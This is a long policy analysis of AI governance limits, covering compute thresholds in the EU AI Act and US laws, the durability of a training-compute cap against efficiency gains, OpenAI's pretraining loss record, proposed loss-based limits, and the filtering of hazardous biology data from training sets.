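A company that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same additional text takes more compute. For very large models, the limit is high. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.5 × 10^26, fifteen times the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class.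 The MIRI treaty draft would prohibit adding more than 10^23 FLOP to an existing model. The Commission calls its one-third figure indicative and expects few modifications to reach it for now.

Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate just under 10^25 FLOP for a model that used nearly 1.3 × 10^25.

### The same number, with more models above it

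The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Epoch AI has separately counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Its list ends around mid-2025, so the number is higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

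Such counts are uncertain because companies often keep their compute figures secret, in which case Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, an error of that size would give an estimate of either 4.5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25, below or above the line.

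The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left the line at 10^25, as the consolidated text of July 2026 shows. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some rules for high-risk applications, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The Commission can move the line without new legislation, and can add benchmarks. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the number. It also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the line to 10^26 and review it periodically.

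The case for raising the threshold follows from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to rise. Grok-3 used 46 times the threshold amount of compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is probably far from the frontier, so its developer would have a good argument for an exemption. A rule against a fixed level of danger, by contrast, would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. The Act's standard rises with the best existing models, which makes sense for deciding where to direct scrutiny but would not work as a ceiling, because it could not hold those models back.

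The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing to provide information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

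The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market, which is the closest the Act comes to forbidding a general-purpose model. A recall responds to the risks of a particular model, and the Act sets no limit on training compute.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable metric for deciding which models deserve a closer look, partly because developers know it early and outsiders can verify it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that a high line spares small companies and universities. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so anyone who crosses the line can probably afford the tests.

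The article gives a further reason to sort by scale. Early, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a benchmark of basic arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, since an all-or-nothing score can hide steady improvement. Either way, a developer may not know which useful or dangerous skills the next model will have, and testing every model above a certain size removes the need to predict them.

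How well outsiders can verify compute depends on their access. Bommasani and colleagues observe that testers can check a developer's risk evaluation by repeating it, but checking how much compute the developer used may require monitoring the hardware. Epoch AI's wide errors illustrate the problem. Heim and Koessler's position is more convincing when a regulator has access to data-centre records.

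They also warn against using compute alone. Once a model crosses the line, they say, test results and a risk assessment should help determine which safeguards the developer needs. They recommend that regulators update the number and add other metrics as the technology changes.

### Does a threshold reward its own evasion?

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute is a poor choice even for a trigger. American banks still want to grow even though the law imposes stricter rules above a certain size. But compute is a cost that AI companies already try to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to. About a year after the original GPT-4 came out, for example, Cohere released a model that outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

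Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad options. If they keep raising the line to follow the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they don't raise it, much of the industry eventually crosses it as costs fall. He would accept reporting requirements at the frontier but otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better guidance for safety tests.

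Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) answers critics of this kind without naming Ball. It proposes using a compute line to select models for testing, with only the test results able to lead to restrictions. Without the line, a government would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including those from startups. Other proposed filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. New dangerous abilities will also probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which the line selects. If tests at one level find nothing alarming, regulators can raise the line and wait for the next generation of models.

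Transformer's article covers the first appearance of an ability and explicitly sets aside its later spread to smaller models, which is Ball's main concern. A trigger can be useful when an ability first appears and nearly useless once it spreads. A ceiling has to work at both stages, because a system that is too dangerous for a large company to build is no safer when a small company builds it.

Ball's point about incentives has proved more accurate for small savings than for large ones. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the EU's duties by using 10 percent less text. But efficiency has not led the largest companies to train with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 had two years earlier. xAI evidently valued the extra ability far more than staying under a reporting threshold.

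Transformer suggests that the law could cover reasoning models either by also counting the compute used in post-training or in answering, or by extending to any model with abilities similar to those of models above the line. It calls the second option "a bit of a fudge". The EU has adopted versions of both, by counting post-training compute and by allowing the designation of models below the line.

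### The American lines at 10^26

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a number ten times higher.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission can add models below the line | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report incidents | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
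| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue line modelled on California's | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |

All four are triggers, unlike some bills in Congress that would ban superintelligence outright. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At that rate, the American threshold will soon have the same problem as the European one.

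The executive order's compute threshold for biology was a thousand times lower than its general one. A model trained on genetic sequences can be dangerous in its field at a scale where a language model would be unremarkable. Drafters can therefore match compute thresholds more closely to a hazard by setting different ones for different kinds of data, if they know which kinds to single out.

Before California passed its law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill relied on compute and training cost, and Newsom questioned whether either should determine which models a law covers. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to protect startups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. A law aimed at misuse should base its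 threshold on what a model can do, and one aimed at disruption across society should base it on how many people use the model.

The report then considers when each metric can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The timing limits what a law can demand, because a developer who learns only after release that a rule applies cannot go back and follow its requirements for handling training data. Letting companies decide whether they are covered can also fail. The report cites an earlier New York AI law that did this, and few companies complied.

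Bommasani and colleagues largely agree with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as an easy-to-apply initial filter and should never be used alone. They consider risk evaluations more promising for safety policy but doubt that enough of them are trustworthy yet. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold. They advise against general measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential model. SB 53 nevertheless adds a revenue threshold, so a company with little revenue and a dangerous model above 10^26 FLOP would have lighter duties than a large competitor with the same model.

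### Turning the trigger into a ban

If the EU banned models above 10^25 FLOP, catching a harmless one would cost much more than it does now. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a model just over the line is dangerous, D the harm if a dangerous one goes ahead, and F the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile if

p × D > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

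p > F ÷ (F + D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary round of tests does 1 unit of harm, forbidding a harmless model does 100, and a dangerous model does 1,000. If the tests reliably catch the danger, they are worth requiring whenever p is above about 1 in 1,000. A ban is worthwhile only if p is above 1 in 11. A legislature that reasons this way would set its threshold for a ban well above its threshold for scrutiny, as Aguirre does with a licence at 10^25 FLOP and a ban at 10^27.

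The MIRI draft sets its ban at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's trigger. The same formula helps explain the lower limit, because D is vastly larger if a dangerous model could kill everyone. If D were a million units, a ban would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded about 1 in 10,000. Scher and colleagues also doubt that tests after training would come in time, which makes the trigger a weaker alternative to a ban.

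A ban on training would also weaken the procedures that correct the EU's errors. A developer can now train a model, measure its abilities and use the scores to argue for an exemption. Under a ban, it could offer only forecasts, which are least reliable for the new abilities that worry regulators most. Designation would come too late for a dangerous model trained under the line. The 30 percent tolerance would also matter more, since an illegal model could go undetected because of an honest error.

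Ball's argument about incentives would be much stronger if the threshold were a ban instead of a trigger, because staying below it would let a company keep building better models, not just avoid some tests and paperwork. Obvious ways to continue would be to distill a model trained before the ban or to modify a model using just under a third of its original compute. The Commission can tolerate these gaps in a filter, but a compute cap would need stricter counting rules from the start.

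## OpenAI's pretraining record and what a fixed amount of compute buys

A compute cap holds AI capability steady only if a given number of operations produces about the same capability every year. Outsiders have had little data to check this, because the leading companies usually keep their compute figures and training results secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released some of its training results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use loss to compare their progress and agree on safety standards.

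### What loss measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. To find its loss, testers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

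loss = average of −ln p

A model's loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gave each a probability of one half. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, equivalent to probabilities of 37 and 40 percent. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, an OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or around 50 percent. Small differences in loss can therefore matter a great deal, but it is hard to predict which ones will. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

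The test text is OpenAI's private code, which the models cannot have memorised from the web. According to the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff considered it their best test.

Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower loss is sometimes the less accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent every time, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent on eight questions and 40 percent on the other two, so it gets two wrong, but its loss is only 0.19.

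### A sevenfold faster fall

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they came out. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plot the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fit two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Before the break, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year:

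0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

The data cover 13 models, and the fit leaves out an internal model that OpenAI has not released. The steeper line is based on only nine months of releases, so a few more models could change its slope considerably.

Mowshowitz reports two doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the newer models would look worse than they are and the early line would be too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits the test set is small.

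### More compute or better methods

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Steady growth in compute alone would not explain the acceleration, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

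A rough calculation shows how widely the contributions of compute and better methods could vary. OpenAI staff have said that each whole GPT number stood for about 100 times more compute, which suggests about ten times more for the half step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step lowered the loss by 0.08. If each further tenfold increase lowered it by the same amount, a fall of 0.156 in a year would take about 90 times more *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods). Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If OpenAI's compute grew at that rate, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 18. If methods improved only threefold, OpenAI's compute would have to have grown thirtyfold.

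In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years (gw, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The commenter thinks OpenAI fixed its problems, then combined the methods and extra computing power it had accumulated in the meantime.

If this is right, part of the fall since February should be counted toward the two years before it. Over those two years and the nine months since, METR's lines give a total fall of about 0.16, or 0.058 a year. That is less than three times the earlier pace, which would have been low because of the delay. The sevenfold figure would then be a poor guide to how fast any fixed amount of compute will gain in value. The delay would still be bad news for anyone setting a cap, because it suggests that gains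 can build up unnoticed and then arrive within months.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, or how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce, have risen over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found a gain of more than 10,000-fold over ten years, or at least 2.5-fold a year. The MIRI treaty draft uses a threefold gain.

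*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher estimates. It uses models of different sizes from Meta's LLaMA family to estimate how ability rises with compute, and attributes the rest of later models' improvement to better methods. The first LLaMA family gives a fivefold gain a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from twofold to tenfold. LLaMA 2 gives fourfold, with an interval from no gain to tenfold. A second way of measuring progress gives eightfold and fourfold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. Fourfold to eightfold is therefore a reasonable current estimate, though threefold and tenfold are also plausible.

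These are averages across the field, and some developers are far ahead of others. Magic, a small AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, around half as much compute as GPT-3. That is a sixth of the compute the MIRI draft would allow, while DeepSeek's own run used about eight times the limit. Drafters who base a cap on published models may therefore be off by a factor of 50 on the day they sign it, or more than three years of progress at threefold a year.

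Epoch AI also publishes a larger number that is easy to confuse with these. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Cheaper chips, lower profit margins and small models distilled from large ones can all reduce the cost of using a model without reducing the compute needed to train a frontier model, so the 13-fold figure should not be used to estimate how long a training cap will last.

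### How long a cap at 10^24 FLOP lasts

Take a cap of C* and a larger run of R operations whose abilities the cap is supposed to keep out of reach. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap will match the larger run after

t = ln(R ÷ C*) ÷ ln g

years. The MIRI cap is 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26, which is 500 times more. With threefold gains, t = ln 500 ÷ ln 3, or about 5.7 years. With tenfold gains it is 2.7 years.

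The largest run is probably bigger now. Companies have published little about the compute used to train their 2026 models, but another year of growth at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold per year would bring the largest run to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 2,500 times the cap.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to match a 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Years to match a 2026 run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
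| 3-fold | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 5-fold | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 8-fold | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The years in each column count from the date of the larger run, because that run already used the methods of its time. On these figures, a run at the cap would match the best pretraining of 2025 between late 2027 and 2031. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that it is the same at 10^24 FLOP as at the frontier, and that every developer has the best methods. It also leaves out everything after pretraining.

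Regulators could instead lower the cap every year to hold AI ability constant. With threefold yearly gains, the cap would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP after about four years, and with tenfold yearly gains, it would have to fall that far after about two. A cap that low would be very hard to enforce, because 16 undeclared chips can reach it in two weeks.

### Ability added after pretraining

OpenAI's record also shows how much a model can improve while its pretraining loss stays the same. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had nearly the same loss but a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica credits much of the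 difference to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers.

For scale, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. In 2026 the mismatch has reversed, with OpenAI's loss breaking sharply from its trend while the index has not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, so a better base model does not raise every score equally. Whatever the reason, a regulator who knew a model's training compute and loss would still have only a rough idea of its abilities.

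Compute spent in use widens the gap. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem once in 100 tries, and that a program can recognise a correct solution. With 300 tries, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

*Beyond Training* suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, without further training, match one trained with 10^26 if it samples many answers or reasons for longer. This works best for tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as code and mathematical proofs. A hundredfold gain would reduce the factor of 500 in the example above to five. Better methods would close that remaining gap in about 18 months if they brought threefold gains each year, or eight months if they brought tenfold gains.

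The drawback is that each answer takes more computing power, so an actor with few chips could get only a few such answers. A limit on total hardware, unlike a training cap, would restrict this approach.

Part of the measured progress seems to depend on this extra compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the faster trend to reinforcement learning, reasoning and heavier use of compute when models answer. One of its four measures, based on a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. But that benchmark also differs from the tasks on which companies have focused their reinforcement learning.

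### Whether a cap slows the search for better methods

The figures in the table assume that researchers would keep finding better methods as fast as before. A cap might prevent this, because many methods help only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues traced the gains of recent years to particular changes and found that two account for 88 percent of the total, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels. One was the move from LSTMs, older networks that process text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was using training compute for smaller models with more text, rather than very large models with relatively little. The advantage of both grows with compute. If future improvements are similar, developers held at 10^24 FLOP would benefit less from them and might never find some.

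Davidson uses invented numbers to illustrate how large this effect could be. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. But part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was bigger. When the company tries the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. In the cap example, closing the 500-fold gap at this rate would take 6.8 years instead of 5.2.

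Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of hardware, and he concludes that dependence on scale is probably a minor obstacle. A cap could have a larger effect than in his example, because the company in his example is free to run bigger experiments every year while it discovers new methods.

There is also evidence that small experiments can produce large gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, half the number that the MIRI draft would let anyone run undeclared. According to a METR analysis from April 2026, summarised in 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, contestants have made training 31 times faster, and developers have since used one of their methods, the Muon optimizer, in large models. Many of the other methods may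 not carry over to frontier training. Magic's result is stronger evidence, because the company developed its methods without a giant cluster and its largest reported run, at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, was only slightly above the MIRI cap.

A cap would therefore probably slow efficiency gains without ending them, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. AI could also speed up the search for these gains. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If efficiency rose a hundredfold per year, the 500-fold gap would close in about 16 months.

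### A limit on loss instead

Pachocki's proposal avoids part of this problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If better methods allow a run to reach a given loss with less compute, the limit still applies, and nobody has to update it. A loss limit also tracks ability more closely than a compute cap does, and its timing is nearly as convenient because developers can forecast loss before a run and measure it during training.

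Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that Anthropic is also concerned that such a limit would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

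Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less than that, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. His result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's choice of code is less of a concern.

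Comparing loss across companies would be difficult. Their tokenizers and training data differ, and OpenAI's private code is a good test only while it stays secret, so OpenAI could not share it with competitors as a common test. A developer might also raise its model's loss on purpose. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss, however capable it is.

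## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Limits on compute or loss hold back all of a model's abilities, including the useful ones. Limits on the content of the training data, such as leaving out certain virology papers, also restrict an input, but they target a single danger. They are therefore a good test of whether every input is as weakly related to danger as compute is.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

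In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text with documents related to biological weapons removed. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then screened the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the total. Building and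 running the two-stage filter took less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train a model.

Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the cap in the MIRI treaty draft. The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark whose fairly harmless questions serve as a proxy for knowledge that a weapons maker would want. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original benchmark, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second format, the team never showed the model the choices side by side and measured the probability it assigned to each one.

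| Training data | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, choices scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

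Guessing scores about 25 percent on the hazard questions. Filtering brought the models down to about that level in the second format, but it removed only around half of their advantage over guessing in the multiple-choice format. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

The filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of parameters and processed the same number of tokens, so a rule based on training compute would treat them alike. Their difference in hazardous knowledge came from the content of the data. The claim that a model's inputs are only loosely related to how dangerous it is therefore holds for compute but is too broad for inputs in general. This evidence is limited because WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and making a weapon takes much more than that. The models were also weak by 2025 standards.

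Filtering held up well against retraining, which matters most for open models, because anyone can download and modify them. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge either, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

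O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, because the text involved amounts to less than 0.1 percent of what the model had already been trained on. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good material, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the missing material was in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still use a scientific text despite lacking the facts themselves. Circuit breaking helped, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without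 the model, which limits how much help the model adds. This limit matters less if the model can reason about the document better than the person can.

### Larger models and missed documents

Work in 2026 has mostly confirmed the result and suggests that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced performance on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and document filtering reduced it to that of one trained with 1/30.

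Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models lose more when a subject is missing from the training data because they learn more of the subject itself, while small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text.

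A limit that gets stronger with scale is attractive because a compute cap weakens as training methods improve. But these results describe the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, and filtered models can also get better at the forbidden subject as they grow. A filtered model could still pass a fixed capability threshold, only later than an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

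Filters let some hazardous examples through. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the filtered models learned the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does with 85 percent of its training compute. Their own method, which trains a separate module for each hazardous subject, reduced this to 60 percent. The developer can switch the modules off for the public and leave them on for trusted users. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much retraining to catch up on medical knowledge as a model with filtering alone.

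Progress on filtering may be slow because testing a new filter properly requires pretraining another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive and error-prone.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a data limit. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies said they filtered their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Satellite images and power records can reveal a large training run but not which documents it uses. An inspector would need access to the data, which the MIRI draft provides for, or would have to test the finished model instead.

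### Virus data in biology models

Some developers of biology models already withhold data. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that, in tests, the model's attempts at proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random". The model could still design viruses that attack only bacteria, a useful related ability. After further training on such viruses, it designed new ones, and 16 of the 285 that researchers tested worked.

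The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, similarly left viral sequences and sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins out of the training data. These decisions are voluntary, and *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model that was trained on viruses after its developers' own assessment put the risk to humans as low.

To measure the effect of withholding such data, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral ones.

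Further training on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost performance for under $80 of computing time. This took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 400 times less than the smallest training run the MIRI draft would monitor, so a compute limit cannot stop people from undoing a data limit in this way. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that retraining also partly restored Evo 2's abilities. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that some hazardous knowledge may remain in a filtered model from the start. Once a biology model is public, the safeguard therefore depends largely on how hard it is to get the withheld data.

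### Grading biological data by danger

Some proposals would therefore control the data at its source. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with controls that depend on the level. The scheme is modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories and would restrict an estimated 1 percent of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), calls for governments to reassess the restrictions regularly and keep data open in almost every other field.

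Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, explains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess. She wants legitimate researchers to have access to the data but opposes anonymous downloads. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the models, with checks on who is using them.

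Results from Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for controlling data. Their models needed data on a given family of viruses to become proficient with it and did not readily generalise from other families. Data also seems to be a bottleneck in biology. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a US National Academies report that treats data as the leading indicator of what biological AI will be able to do and finds good datasets scarce outside a few areas.

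Much of the relevant data is already public, and nobody can withdraw it, which weakens the proposal. Controls would work better for data that scientists have yet to produce. They could also hinder vaccine developers, who need information about the same viruses. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the early weeks of an outbreak, when laboratories around the world need a new virus's genome quickly.

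### Why AI research is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It has been less reliable against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Automating AI research also depends on general skills. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), testers measure progress towards it by giving models machine-learning engineering tasks or asking them to reproduce published papers. These tasks require programming, mathematics and reasoning. Models learn those skills from material throughout their training data, and customers pay for them.

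Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with useful ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. One of the subjects they removed was code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, and the models still learned the mainstream languages. This is far from showing that a developer could remove the ability to do AI research and keep the ability to program.

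Leaving machine learning papers out of the training data would not stop a model that can program and reason from reading them in its prompt, as the filtered models did with biology abstracts. An outsider trying to supply the missing biology text may struggle to find it, but an AI company has the machine learning papers, its own code and a strong motive to use them. The company could also build the model's skill at AI research through reinforcement learning, by rewarding it for successful experiments. Preventing all this by filtering would mean removing so much code and mathematics that the filter would crudely limit the model's general ability.

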